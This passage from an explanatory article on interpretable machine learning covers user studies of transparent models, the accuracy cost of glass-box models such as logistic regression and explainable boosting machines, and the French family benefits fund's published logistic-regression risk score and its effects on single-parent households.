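Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the numbers distracted people from the apartment itself. Participants who could predict the model's output well may also have stuck too closely to the high figure they had just worked out. The fourth experiment, which warned participants about the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms, supports the distraction explanation. Such a warning isn't a complete remedy, though, because a bank or hospital would first need a way to recognise unusual cases. Asking people for their own estimate first is easier to arrange, but only the third experiment tried it, and that experiment differed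 from the others in several ways.

The weights did help the researchers find the flaw. They noticed the weight of $350,000 per bathroom and designed the apartment to exploit it, which they say would have been much harder with a black box. So visible weights may be more useful to an auditor who searches for bad cases in advance than to an employee who handles one case after another.

Auditors can miss problems too. *Interpreting Interpretability* (Kaur, Nori and colleagues, 2020) reports this from a study of 11 data scientists at a large technology company, who examined a model that predicted income. Six had an additive model, which sums one curve per feature, and a display of its curves. The other five had a black box and a display of Shapley values. The researchers had tampered with the data, for example by changing the age of a tenth of the high earners to 38, which produced a spike in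 predicted income at that age.

Four of the 11 participants noticed the spike, three noticed that two columns recorded the same information about education, and one noticed that the data listed federal employees under three names. On average, they found 2.5 of six problems, yet they rated their understanding of the displays at 5.6 out of 7. One participant said of the spike, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense."

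Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 data scientists. They scrambled the feature names for about half the participants, so that the least important features appeared most important. This lowered people's confidence that the model was reasonable, but not their ratings of its readiness for use. Across all groups, about two thirds leaned towards using the model. Only 2 per cent could accurately describe the score on the axis of the single-feature charts. For an additive classifier, that score is a contribution to the log-odds, the same unit that caused trouble in the bank's study.

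In the survey, people with the glass-box additive model read the charts more accurately than people with Shapley values, and found it less effort. More experienced participants were more reluctant to deploy the model. But every participant had some kind of display, so the study can't show whether the displays caused the excessive trust or whether data scientists would have missed the same problems without them.

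### Deciding with the model's help

People often prefer their own judgement to an algorithm's even when the algorithm is more accurate. Psychologists call this algorithm aversion, and many hope that people will accept a model more readily once they can see how it works.

The apartment experiments give little support to this hope. On ordinary apartments, people followed a model with two visible weights no more closely than a black box with eight features, although in the first experiment they reported slightly more confidence in the visible model, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The third experiment measured how far people moved from their own estimate towards the model's, and again there was no significant difference. On average, participants would have done better by copying the model.

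Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, compared the effects of seeing a model and being able to overrule it. They paid 280 people to predict hourly bike rentals as accurately as possible. Participants could use an additive model with an average error of 80 bikes, and about half of them saw its curves. Before starting, 180 of the participants had to decide once whether to use the model for all 20 predictions.

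| Condition | Share who chose the model |
|---|---|
| Saw the curves | 64% |
| Didn't see the curves | 60% |
| Could adjust each prediction by up to 50 bikes | 74% |
| Couldn't adjust the predictions | 51% |

Being allowed to adjust the predictions clearly mattered. The effect of the curves wasn't significant, but the experiment was too small to rule out a useful one. The published counts give a 95 per cent interval of about −11 to +18 percentage points for the 4-point difference. People who saw the curves also had a lower average error, 109 bikes against 116. Bohlen and colleagues calculate that detecting an effect this small reliably would take 1,289 participants. Participants saw the curves only once, before they knew they would have to choose, so many may have barely looked at them.

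These two studies seem to contradict the finding that data scientists trust displays too much. The difference may lie in the tasks. Bohlen and colleagues paid people for accuracy and had them commit to the model or reject it, whereas the data scientists only rated a model they would never have to use.

Explanations may help more when people can respond to them. *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning* tests a system that explains each prediction and lets the user explain corrections to it. Participants' understanding rose by 52 per cent, and they corrected mistakes up to twice as efficiently.

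### What the tasks leave out

Most of this evidence concerns weights and curves. Naive Bayes also seems well suited to correction by users, because they can change one word's likelihood ratio without disturbing the others. In *Why-oriented end-user debugging of naive Bayes text classification*, Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2011) studied the obstacles ordinary users meet when they try this and the information they need. A test of whether people can read such a model should also cover double counting. Researchers could show participants the flu table with its two identical fever columns and ask whether they believe the resulting 55 per cent.

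k-nearest neighbours needs a different test, because anyone can count five votes. It is harder to predict whether the result would change if the case changed, which nobody could work out from the nearest borrower's record alone. The survey *Natural Example-Based Explainability* (2023) cites an experiment by Humer and colleagues that compares examples with other explanations for helping people make decisions. Such results apply to k-NN only if the examples shown are the cases that voted.

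The participants also differ from the people these models affect. Most were online workers who spent less than an hour on tasks about apartments, wine or bikes. A refused applicant has more reason to study the weights, and a doctor who uses the same model every day has time to learn how it behaves. Doctors would also bring medical knowledge that could help them notice an odd case, whereas Slack and colleagues used artificial data to keep such knowledge out.

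Predicting a model's output is also only one part of understanding it, as *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) points out. In that experiment, only some participants predicted the model well, even when its explanations were entirely correct. Even someone who predicted every output of the pneumonia model could still wrongly believe that asthma protects patients. To test for that mistake, researchers would have to ask participants what would happen to a patient with asthma who was sent home.

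## Measuring the accuracy given up for transparency

Choosing a glass-box model gives up accuracy if a black box would have predicted better from the same data. The loss ranges from almost nothing to most of the model's usefulness, depending on the data, and a careless comparison can exaggerate or hide it.

### A fair comparison

A fair comparison gives both models the same cases, the same split into training and test data, and the same information about each case, though not necessarily in identical columns. Boosted trees, a common black box that adds up hundreds of small decision trees, can learn from raw income figures that risk falls steeply up to a certain income and then levels off. A logistic regression can represent this only if an analyst first sorts income into ranges or adds a curved term. Skipping that step understates the accuracy a competent analyst could get from logistic regression.

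Both models also need tuning, which means trying different settings and keeping those that do best on data kept apart from the final test. Cheng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *TabAbax*, report the October 2026 rankings of two public benchmarks, BeyondArena and TabArena. Both use Elo, a rating system from chess. Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025), in *TabArena*, explain that a gap of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1 that the higher-rated method wins on a given dataset:

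expected share of wins = 1 / (1 + 10^(−gap/400))

On BeyondArena's 98 classification datasets, tuned boosted trees from the program LightGBM have a rating of 1,113 and a tuned linear model has 918, so the trees should win on 75 per cent of datasets. Against a linear model with default settings, the tuned trees should win on 82 per cent. If only the linear model is tuned, the trees' expected share drops to 59 per cent. Someone could therefore make the trees' advantage look larger or smaller by tuning only one of the models.

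The measure has to suit the decision. If 5 per cent of borrowers default, a model that approves everyone is 95 per cent accurate but useless, because it identifies no defaulters. The AUC avoids this problem by comparing the scores of defaulters with those of borrowers who repaid. But it depends only on the order of the scores, so a bank that uses the probabilities should also check calibration, and a bank with a fixed threshold should add up the cost of its errors at that threshold.

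A difference between models also means little without an estimate of its uncertainty. Koike (2026), in *BAM*, tested several models on five different splits of each dataset. On 712 Titanic passengers, logistic regression had an average AUC of 0.855 and a more flexible model 0.865, but each model's AUC had a standard deviation of nearly 0.04 across the splits. On a larger dataset about income, the gap was 0.022 and the standard deviations were 0.003, so the advantage was much clearer. Because both models are tested on the same cases, comparing them split by split is more precise than comparing their averages.

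Even a careful test can use poor data. Erickson and colleagues examined 1,053 datasets from earlier benchmarks and kept 51. They rejected the rest because, for example, they were duplicates, were too small or had no real prediction task. They also found datasets that shared a name and a source but had different features or labels, which makes scores from separate studies hard to compare.

### The trade-off debate

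The statistician Leo Breiman argued in 2001 that simple, readable models are generally not the most accurate. According to *The Price of Interpretability* (2019), he gave machine learning two aims, to predict outcomes and to show how they relate to the features. If he is right about accuracy, the same model often can't provide both the best predictions and the most readable account.

Rudin calls it a myth that accuracy must be traded for transparency. The claim applies to well-prepared tables with meaningful columns, where Rudin says there is *often* no significant difference in performance between complex classifiers and simple ones.

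Rudin's evidence includes a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, with records going back to the 1890s. On any fixed version of the data, the algorithms differed by at most 1 per cent. The team gained more accuracy by reading its models, finding errors in the data and trying again. Rudin also reports that three rules match the accuracy of COMPAS, the secret score with more than 130 inputs. They predict an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three.

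In both examples, the outcome depends heavily on things nobody recorded. A complex model can gain little accuracy there, so the examples don't show what happens when the data contain a strong and complicated pattern. Still, Rudin is right that many people assume the trade-off exists instead of measuring it. One well-known chart of the trade-off, from the US defence research agency DARPA, has no units on its axes and isn't based on data.

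An older finding supports a middle position. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) cites work by David Hand in which simple models often achieved more than 90 per cent of the predictive power of complex ones. Suppose always guessing the more common class is wrong 20 per cent of the time, and the best model is wrong 10 per cent of the time. A simple model that achieves 90 per cent of that improvement is wrong 11 per cent of the time. The difference hardly matters for film recommendations, but in a screening programme for a million people it means 10,000 more errors.

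### Additive models as a middle course

An additive model is more flexible than logistic regression but keeps its sum of contributions. It replaces each weight with a curve:

log-odds = w₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

The reader looks up each feature's contribution on its curve instead of multiplying, then adds the contributions as before. In an additive version of the loan model, the income curve could fall steeply up to €30,000 and then flatten. Some additive models also include terms for a few pairs of features, which software can draw as heat maps.

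The explainable boosting machine (EBM) is a widely used additive model. It starts with a flat curve for each feature and trains a tiny decision tree on the current errors, using only one feature. It adds a small part of that tree's output to the feature's curve, moves on to the next feature, and cycles through the features many times. Since each tree uses a single feature, all the trees for a feature such as income add up to one curve. The EBM then looks for the pairs of features that would most reduce the remaining errors.

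Koike's results show how much the curves and the pairs contribute. All the models had default settings. The last row gives the typical error in predicted rentals, so lower is better there:

| Dataset | Linear or logistic regression | EBM, curves only | EBM with pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Titanic survival (AUC) | 0.855 | 0.857 | 0.865 |
| Income (AUC) | 0.907 | 0.928 | 0.929 |
| Diabetes (AUC) | 0.825 | 0.829 | 0.831 |
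| Bike rentals (error) | 141.9 | 99.8 | 49.4 |

For income, the curves account for almost all of the improvement. For bike rentals, adding pairs of features halves the error that remains after fitting the curves. Much of that reduction probably comes from pairing the hour with the type of day, since eight in the morning is busy on working days but not at weekends, and a single curve for the hour cannot represent both.

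EBMs can match much less readable models. Krishnamoorthy (2026), in *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data*, compared tuned models on 24 real datasets. LightGBM had an average AUC of 0.909, and the EBM had about 0.908, within 0.0001 of XGBoost, another boosted-tree program. In 1,000 random pairs of one positive and one negative case, LightGBM would score the positive case higher in only one or two more pairs than the EBM would.

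The trade-off is a longer model, since an EBM with 20 features and up to 256 steps per curve can contain 5,120 numbers before it includes any pairs of features. Koike complains that the curves and heat maps are often so jagged that nobody can check them against what experts know. The risk is real, as data scientists overlooked a spike at age 38. Koike's own model allows only 15 smooth hills or valleys, each over a pair of features. Its error on bike rentals was 66.0, between those of the two EBMs, and its AUC on income was 0.912, closer to that of logistic regression.

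Choosing the pairs is difficult when neither feature is useful alone, as with the loan forms that are wrong when exactly one of two conditions holds. Krishnamoorthy scores each pair by its interaction information:

information from both features together − information from the first − information from the second

Information here means how much knowing the features reduces uncertainty about the label. The box and the name on the loan forms provide 1 bit together and none separately, so they score 1 − 0 − 0 = 1 bit, the maximum. The clinic's two identical fever columns get a negative score because together they provide no more information than either one does alone.

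On the loan forms, the EBM's curves explain none of the error, so all of it remains until the right pair removes it. This contradicts Krishnamoorthy's argument that an EBM may overlook pairs like the box and the name because features without individual effects leave little error for a pair to explain. But Krishnamoorthy's method did beat the EBM on datasets with strong pairs and weak individual features, so EBMs may miss such pairs for other reasons, such as having many candidates to choose from.

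A black box can also help choose the pairs. In *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models*, Jia, Singh and colleagues (2026) trained an EBM with four combinations of features that a tabular foundation model appeared to rely on. Among six models ranked on small regression datasets, the foundation model TabPFN had an average rank of 1.63 (1 is best), the EBM 2.26, XGBoost 3.30 and linear regression 4.33. The black box influences which terms the EBM contains, but anyone can still check the EBM's predictions by adding up those terms.

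### Glass boxes against each other

Billa and colleagues compared seven interpretable classifiers on 79 two-class datasets: logistic regression, naive Bayes, k-NN, two additive models and two kinds of decision tree. They included no black boxes, so their results can't show how much accuracy is lost by choosing a transparent model. They used four different splits per dataset and tried up to 50 settings for each model. They measured the F1 score, which is high only if a model finds most of the positive cases without many false alarms.

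EBMs scored slightly higher than the other models, and naive Bayes scored clearly lower. The remaining models' scores overlapped so much that they had no stable order, either on F1 or on a measure based on the predicted probabilities.

The poor result for naive Bayes contrasts with the favourable one that Domingos and Pazzani reported on 28 datasets in 1997. One reason may be that Billa and colleagues gave each category its own yes-or-no column. A feature with two categories can then become two columns that always hold opposite values, and naive Bayes would count the same evidence twice.

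Billa and colleagues also tried to predict the best classifier from properties of the dataset, such as its size, the number of features and how much the classes overlap. When they split the datasets in half by each property, the only pattern that stood out was that logistic regression did relatively better where a single feature separated the classes well. A model trained to predict the gap between two classifiers rarely did better than always guessing the average gap. An analyst therefore has little choice but to train several classifiers and compare them.

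Transparency can also require more computing time. One of the two tree methods searches for the smallest accurate tree. Its trees were easier to read than ordinary ones and nearly as accurate, but took about a hundred times as long to train.

### Glass boxes against black boxes

Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2024), in *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off*, compared seven additive models with seven common machine-learning models on 20 datasets. After 68,500 training runs, they concluded that there is no strict trade-off between accuracy and interpretability for tabular data, which refutes the idea that only black boxes can be highly accurate. The result doesn't imply that every glass box is highly accurate, since additive models are among the most flexible glass boxes.

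For plain linear models, the gap is larger. These are some of the BeyondArena ratings for classification from Cheng and colleagues. The last column shows how much lower the error would be, on average, if one switched to the best method for each dataset:

| Method | Elo | Expected wins against the tuned linear model | Possible cut in error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumo-Tabular (foundation model) | 1,405 | 94% | 10% |
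| TabPFN-3.5 (foundation model) | 1,377 | 93% | 13% |
| CatBoost (boosted trees, tuned) | 1,158 | 80% | 21% |
| LightGBM (boosted trees, tuned) | 1,113 | 75% | 22% |
| Random forest (tuned) | 940 | 53% | 28% |
| Linear model (tuned) | 918 | | 32% |

Elo ignores the size of each win, so a method could rank highly by winning narrowly on most datasets. The last column helps by showing how much the error falls. For a linear model with an AUC of 0.90, and so an error (1 − AUC) of 0.10, a 32 per cent cut in error would raise the AUC to about 0.93.

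Breiman's random forest barely beats the linear model on these datasets. The linear model's average rank is slightly worse than the forest's, but it does better on a version of the average that rewards places near the top (17.0 against 22.0, where lower is better). Its results are therefore more uneven, among the best on some datasets and among the worst on others, so the average gap between the two models is a poor guide to the gap on any one dataset.

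TabArena, which covers both classification and regression, also rates k-NN at 993, close to the linear model's 988. LightGBM is rated 1,411 and Kumo-Tabular 1,957. At these ratings, LightGBM should beat either simple method on about 92 per cent of datasets. By default, TabArena averages eight copies of a model trained on different parts of the data, so even its linear entry is not quite a single list of weights.

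When Rudin wrote in 2018, the most accurate black boxes for tabular data were boosted trees, random forests and neural networks. Tabular foundation models are now well ahead of all three and still improving. *Seldon TFM family* (2026) reports a score of 1,904 on TabArena for its own model, 94 points behind the leader. Mindful Modeler's *When trees still beat tabular foundation models* reports that the newest foundation models have a win rate of about 83 per cent on another benchmark, though trees still win on some datasets. So an EBM that matches boosted trees may no longer match the best available model. KernelICL makes a foundation model's last step readable and keeps most of the accuracy, but the inputs to that step remain unreadable.

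### Where the gap is large

The gap is widest when single features mean little until combined, as in raw text. The sentences "the film is good, not bad" and "the film is bad, not good" contain the same words the same number of times. Any classifier that uses only word counts must give them the same probability, whether logistic regression, naive Bayes, k-NN or an EBM. A network that processes the words in order can distinguish them. An analyst could add pairs of neighbouring words as features, but a vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 100 million ordered pairs, and pairs would still not capture longer phrases.

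In an image, a feature is the brightness at one position. If a cat moves ten pixels to the left, almost every feature around it changes. A logistic regression has one weight per position, so it can't represent "a cat, wherever it is". Neural networks can apply the same small pattern detector at every position and combine the results over many layers. Rudin accepts that deep learning has a major advantage in computer vision, but argues that designers can build some kinds of interpretability into such networks without losing accuracy.

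Tables can have the same problem to a lesser degree. Additive models with pairs reduce it, as the bike rentals show, but *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) notes that they lose accuracy on data dominated by interactions among many features. Krishnamoorthy's method also stops at pairs and gets worse on such data. A term for three features is already hard to draw, and one for five is practically unreadable.

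Categorical features may also affect how much accuracy is lost. In a comparison by the industry analyst AIMultiple, logistic regression had an average AUC of 91.2 per cent on a group of purely numerical datasets, against 93.7 for the leading foundation model. On tables that mixed numbers and categories, its average was only 77.5. Those tables may be harder, since the best models also score lower on them. But a feature such as postcode puts logistic regression at a disadvantage, because the model needs a separate weight for every postcode and may have few cases from which to learn each one.

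### Linear models in a changing world

Benchmarks that split their data at random test a model on cases from the same source as its training data, but a bank or hospital will use the model on next year's cases, perhaps in another city. Lin, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Why Linear Models Can Still Work in a Complex and Changing World*, argue that a linear model can be more accurate on such cases because it cannot learn complicated rules that hold only in one place.

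Suppose a hospital repeats a blood test at night only when a doctor is worried. A high result at night then signals danger, and a flexible model will learn this combination. At another hospital, which tests everyone at night, the same combination means much less. A random split of the first hospital's records would correctly show the flexible model's advantage there.

Lin and colleagues work out when the linear model wins. They split the best possible prediction into a linear part, which is the same in both places, and a non-linear remainder, which may change. Let G be the average squared size of the remainder in the training data, and A the fraction of it that carries over to the new place. If A is 1, it carries over completely; if A is 0, it disappears. The errors that the two models add to the unavoidable ones are

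linear model, which ignores the remainder: A² × G

flexible model, which expects all of it: (1 − A)² × G

With A = 0.8, the linear model's error is 0.64G and the flexible model's is 0.04G, so the flexible model is much better. With A = 0.4, the errors are 0.16G and 0.36G, so the linear model is better. The two are equal at A = 0.5. The new place may also have non-linear patterns unlike any in the training data, but these add the same amount to both errors.

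This calculation assumes that both models learned their rules perfectly. With limited data, the flexible model usually makes larger estimation errors, which raises the break-even point to

0.5 + (extra estimation error of the flexible model) / (2G)

If the extra error is 0.2G, the linear model wins whenever less than 60 per cent of the remainder carries over.

The result applies to predictions of a number, judged by squared error, and Lin and colleagues say that classification needs a separate analysis. It also assumes that the linear part stays the same, which can easily be false. The negative weight for asthma in the pneumonia model is linear, and it would fail in any hospital that didn't send asthma patients to intensive care. Ignoring the complicated pattern is a mistake if that pattern is stable.

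In medicine, the extra flexibility may often bring little benefit. Lin and colleagues cite a review of clinical studies in which machine learning didn't consistently outperform logistic regression. But flexible models still lead the overall ranking in BeyondArena, which includes datasets split by time or by group. Neither result measures how much of the non-linear part still holds in a new setting. To measure this, Lin and colleagues recommend holding out a whole hospital, region or year as the test data. They suggest starting with a linear model, then adding curves, pairwise interactions and more complex terms, and keeping only the gains that hold up on the test data.

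### Why a simple accurate model may exist

For many datasets, a large group of models are almost equally good, and no single one is best. The Rashomon set consists of all models of a given kind whose accuracy is within a small margin of the best. Breiman took the name from a Japanese film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event.

Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2022) use the size of this set to explain why simple models often do well. If many different models are nearly optimal, it would be surprising if none of them were simple. For example, suppose a model has two weights, and every pair of weights within a distance of 0.4 from the best pair is accurate enough. Call a model simple if both of its weights are multiples of 0.5, like the points on a scorecard. Wherever the best pair lies, a simple pair is at most 0.5/√2 ≈ 0.35 away, so the set must contain at least one simple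 model.

The argument depends on three conditions. First, the set must be large enough, because a set with a radius of 0.2 might fall between the simple models and contain none. Second, the simple models must be spread throughout the larger family. With 16 weights instead of two, the nearest simple model on the same grid could be as far as 1.0 away, so the set would need a much larger radius. Third, models that are close together must make similar predictions, or a simple model near the best one would not be guaranteed similar accuracy.

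Noise tends to enlarge the set of accurate models, because when chance decides many outcomes, no model can be much more accurate than the others. This fits Rudin's examples of rearrest and grid failures. For clean images, the set may contain nothing as simple as a short list of pixel weights. The argument also proves only that a simple model exists, so someone still has to find it. Rosenberger, Schröppel and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating the Rashomon Effect*, note that finding some members of the set is fairly easy, but describing all of it is an open research problem. In practice, the quickest test is to train a good simple model and compare its accuracy with that of a complex one.

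### Equally accurate models that disagree

The same abundance makes it harder to draw conclusions from the one model that a bank or court uses. Rosenberger and colleagues trained 92 versions of an EBM on bike rentals, all with comparable accuracy. Some left out the weekday or the wind speed, some included one pair of features and others three, and some had a temperature curve that was not allowed to change direction. Someone reading a version without wind speed might conclude that wind doesn't matter, while a colleague with another version studied the curve for wind speed, and both would be reading their model correctly. *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?* (2020) likewise found that different algorithms for additive models gave different insights into the same data.

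This happens with correlated features, where the weight can move from one column to another, but it doesn't require near copies. Two models can use quite different information and make equally many mistakes about different people. Suppose two loan models each misjudge 20 of 100 applicants. If they misjudge the same 20, they agree about everyone. If they misjudge different people, they disagree about 40, and each of those 40 decisions depends on which model the bank chose. In general, two yes-or-no classifiers can disagree only where exactly one of them is wrong, so

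share of conflicting decisions ≤ error rate of the first + error rate of the second

Marx, Calmon and Ustun (2020), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, measured how often linear models with similar accuracy give conflicting predictions on real data. On ProPublica's COMPAS data, they found a model within 1 per cent of the best model's accuracy that reversed its prediction for over 17 per cent of people. For 44 per cent of people, at least one model within that margin disagreed with the best model.

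For a defendant in that 44 per cent, the published weights show exactly how the court's model reached its result, but not whether an equally good model would have reached the same one. Black boxes have the same problem, but linear models make it easier to investigate because a program can search for the competing weights that change the most decisions.

Lin and colleagues point out that models with the same score in the training environment can rely on different rules and perform differently in a new environment. This gives the analyst a reason to choose carefully within the Rashomon set, for example by testing the candidates on another region or asking a doctor which curves make sense. Choosing the version that people like best is riskier. Rosenberger and colleagues let each user's reactions determine which EBM they saw, and the users ended up with a variety of models. Two managers at the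 same company could therefore come away with different beliefs about what drives rentals.

A bank can look for conflicts between models before it chooses one. It can train several with different samples, settings and subsets of features, keep those within its accuracy margin, and run every applicant through all of them. If they all refuse an applicant, the refusal doesn't depend on which of them the bank chooses. If they disagree, a loan officer can look at the case or ask for more information.

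## Publishing a model's weights: the French benefits score

France's national family benefits fund, known as Cnaf, pays benefits to 13.8 million households a month. Much of the money depends on what households declare about their income, work and family, so the fund's local offices check some of the declarations. To help inspectors choose which to check, the fund uses a logistic regression to give every household a monthly risk score. It published the model's weights in January 2026, after campaigners had spent more than three years asking for them. Anyone can now calculate a score from the weights, but the weights alone can't show whether the score sends inspectors disproportionately to poor households and single parents, which is the main accusation against it.

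### How the weights became public

La Quadrature du Net (2022), a French digital rights group, asked the fund for the model's variables, coefficients, standard errors and odds ratios. In March 2023 the fund released part of the code, but only for versions it no longer used. In October 2024 La Quadrature and 14 other organisations took the fund to the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, over its refusal to scrap the score (case no. 498440).

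The fund put a new model into use in January 2026 and published its code on 15 January. Five days later, according to La Quadrature du Net's *Mémoire en observations* (2026), the fund was still arguing in court that the current code should stay secret, and did not mention that it had published it. The model in use when the lawsuit began dated from 2018, and La Quadrature had still not received that model's weights when it filed this brief on 30 January. The fund's website now has an undated table of those weights, Cnaf's *Modèle DMDE 2018*.

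Ten more organisations have joined the case, and La Quadrature du Net (2026) expected a public hearing in spring 2026. No ruling had been found by early December 2026.

### What the model predicts

Lucie Gonzalez, Cnaf's head of statistics, says in *Transparence et garanties éthiques autour de l’algorithme d’appui aux contrôles des CAF* (2026) that the fund kept logistic regression because people can read it and see the effect of each variable. The model predicts whether a household has received at least €600 too much over at least six months. It is used to detect errors of any kind, and only 7 per cent of the checks it prompted in 2024 led to a finding of fraud.

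The fund's statisticians trained the model on 12,000 files that inspectors had checked at random, of which 18 per cent contained such an overpayment. Using random checks was a good decision because, if inspectors had chosen the files themselves, the model would have learned the inspectors' habits along with the households' risks.

The model has two versions. Since March 2025, the fund has filled in households' quarterly income forms in advance with data from employers and other public bodies, which should prevent many errors. One version, with 17 features, covers the months before this change, and the other, with 11, covers the months after it. Inspectors can go back two years, so the score combines both versions until March 2027. A later edition of Cnaf's *Présentation détaillée du « Datamining Données entrantes » 2026* gives the formula, which for a household with at least two years on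 file is

score = (months before × first version's score + months after × second version's score) / 24

Suppose a household gets 0.6 from the first version and 0.4 from the second. At the start of January 2026, the previous two years contained 14 months before the change and 10 after it, so the household's score was (14 × 0.6 + 10 × 0.4)/24 = 0.52. By March 2027 the score will be 0.4, even if the household's circumstances haven't changed. The average of two logistic regressions is not a logistic regression, so a reader has to work through each version separately before averaging.

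### Reading the published odds ratios

Cnaf's *Présentation détaillée du « Datamining données entrantes » 2026* (2026) lists every odds ratio. The table below applies the first version to two invented households, a single parent and a well-paid couple, each with two young children. Both households have an odds ratio of 1 on every feature the table leaves out.

| Feature | Single parent | Odds ratio | Couple | Odds ratio |
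|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work situation | "Other situations" | 1 | Both work | 0.8 |
| Income, relative to the minimum wage | 0.8 times | 1.1 | 3 times | 0.5 |
| All benefits, per month | €900 | 1.5 | €150 | 1 |
| In-work benefit, per month | €200 | 1.9 | None | 1 |
| Child support on the quarterly form | Declares none | 1.9 | Not applicable | 1 |
| Product | | 6.0 | | 0.4 |

The single parent's odds of a long overpayment are about 15 times the couple's. If the couple's score were 5 per cent, the single parent's would be about 44 per cent. A reader can't calculate either score from the fund's list of odds ratios alone, because the list leaves out the intercept.

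The child-support feature seems mainly to mark who fills in the quarterly income form, which people use to claim the in-work benefit or the minimum income. The form asks about child support, and households that declare they receive none get the same odds ratio, 1.9, as households that declare some. Only those to whom the question doesn't apply get 1, although a diagram in the fund's document lists child support among the things that raise the risk. In the sample, 55 per cent answered yes or no and at most 57 per cent received one of the two benefits, which fits this reading. Half of all households get the higher odds for answering no, though La Quadrature cites the feature as discrimination based on family situation.

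If this reading is right, the odds ratio of 1.2 for a small in-work benefit is also misleading by itself. Anyone who receives the benefit must fill in the form, so their odds are 1.2 × 1.9 = 2.3 times those of a similar household that claims neither benefit.

The weight for large families is also easy to misread. Among households with more than €525 a month in family allowances, 29 per cent of files contained a long overpayment, against 19 per cent for households with no family allowances. Yet the odds ratio for these large families is 0.8, because the weight compares households that are alike on the other 16 features, and large families often receive other benefits that raise their scores.

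The fund itself has confused odds with probabilities. It says that the score rises by a factor of 2.9 for households that have repeatedly corrected the pre-filled income downwards by more than €150 a month. A score of 0.5 would then become 1.45, which is impossible. Multiplying the odds by 2.9 instead gives a score of 0.74. The reading note for the 2018 model's table similarly treats an odds ratio of 1.6 as a probability 1.6 times as high.

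The fund's list also lacks the standard errors that La Quadrature asked for in 2022, which would matter most for rare situations. For example, a recent change in self-employment has an odds ratio of 1.8, but only about 1 per cent of the sample, or roughly 120 files, had such a change. With so few files, a rough 95 per cent interval for the ratio runs from 1.3 to 2.6.

### Single-parent families

The new model has no feature for single parenthood. In 2025 the fund set up an ethics committee of outside experts, user associations, board members and staff. A working group of the committee examined whether the model treats single parents unfairly. The group's conclusions are in Cnaf's *Réunion du 4 novembre 2025 d’un groupe de travail du comité d’éthique* (2025).

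The working group concentrated on the feature that records the work situation of the claimant and any partner. It places 98 per cent of single-parent families in "other situations", along with most people who live alone and couples in which only the claimant's partner works. "Other situations" is the reference category, so its odds ratio is 1. The working group took this to mean that the category carries no extra risk, and concluded that the feature doesn't discriminate directly against single parents.

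A reference category has an odds ratio of 1 whatever its risk. Two-earner couples have an odds ratio of 0.8, so if the fund had made them the reference, "other situations" would have 1/0.8 = 1.25. La Quadrature's test for direct discrimination is whether a protected characteristic has an odds ratio above 1, so its result also depends on the choice of reference. On this feature, a single parent has 1.25 times the odds of a two-earner couple, whichever category is the reference.

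Even a correct reading of this feature says little about how single parents fare overall. For that one has to run the model on the population and count:

| Group of files | Single-parent families' share |
|---|---|
| All files | About 16% |
| Files with a long overpayment | 27% |
| Top 5% of scores, version for periods after pre-filling | 40% |
| Top 5% of scores, version for periods before pre-filling | 43% |
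| Top 1% of scores, 2018 model | 49% |

The first figure follows from others in the minutes. Long overpayments appear in 31 per cent of single-parent families' files, against 18 per cent of all files. If these families account for 27 per cent of such overpayments, they must make up about 16 per cent of all files (0.27 × 18/31).

Single-parent families are therefore about twice as likely as other households to have a long overpayment (31 against 16 per cent). But in the version of the model for periods before pre-filling, they are about four times as likely to score in the top 5 per cent (14 against 3.4 per cent).

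The second gap is larger because a ranking selects extreme scores. Suppose the log-odds of both groups follow bell curves of the same width, and the curve for single parents lies 0.72 standard deviations higher. Single parents would then make up 43 per cent of the top 5 per cent of scores and 54 per cent of the top 1 per cent. This can happen even if the model is perfectly calibrated for both groups.

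Removing a sensitive feature doesn't necessarily change the result. In the 2018 model, single parents had an odds ratio of 1.7 relative to couples with children, and claimants from outside the EU had one of 1.6 relative to French claimants. The fund dropped both features, yet single-parent families make up 43 per cent of the top 5 per cent in both the 2018 model and the new version for periods before pre-filling. The remaining features can still give single parents high odds, as income, benefits and the quarterly form did in the invented example.

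Other groups show the same pattern. The new model uses neither nationality nor disability as an input, but La Quadrature, citing an internal study by the fund, reports that the highest scores go to a disproportionate number of households with a claimant or partner from outside the EU, and of families who receive an allowance for a disabled child.

### The fund's explanation

The fund attributes these differences to the benefits themselves. According to Cnaf's *Séance du comité d’éthique sur les usages des données, des algorithmes* (2025), it told the committee that the features follow the rules of each benefit, and that some rules lead to more mistakes than others. The in-work benefit, for example, depends on income that people must declare every quarter. Households with no income have less to get wrong, and the model targets them less than households with low and changing incomes. The fund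 also said that the 2018 and 2025 models give similar results for most groups because the benefits system hasn't fundamentally changed.

The 31 per cent figure supports this account. If it comes from the random checks, as the 18 per cent does, it can't be the result of inspectors looking harder at single parents.

But the figure also depends on which errors the fund decided to count, which the weights don't show. The model covers only overpayments, because the fund says about 60 per cent of them remain uncorrected after two years, compared with 10 per cent of underpayments. The minimum of €600 also matters, because a household with large benefits can reach it through a smaller proportional error. The fund accepts that receiving more than €200 a month mechanically increases the risk of being in the target group. When the working group discussed the effect of a higher minimum, such as €1,000,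 the fund replied that finding out would mean building a whole new model, which would be a disproportionate amount of work. So the fund can't say how much of the single parents' share comes from its choice of target.

Members of the ethics committee also pointed out that an algorithm can't satisfy every definition of fairness at once. Checking the highest-risk households first means that careful single parents face more checks than careful couples, but checking each group in proportion to its size would mean checking some low-risk households ahead of high-risk ones.

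### What inspectors do with the ranking

In 2024 the score prompted 46 per cent of the 91,000 checks that inspectors made in person. The fund stresses that the score prompted only 166,000 checks in all, less than 1 per cent of the total. But 92 per cent of the 31.5 million checks in that total were automatic data exchanges with other public bodies, which are much less intrusive than in-person checks.

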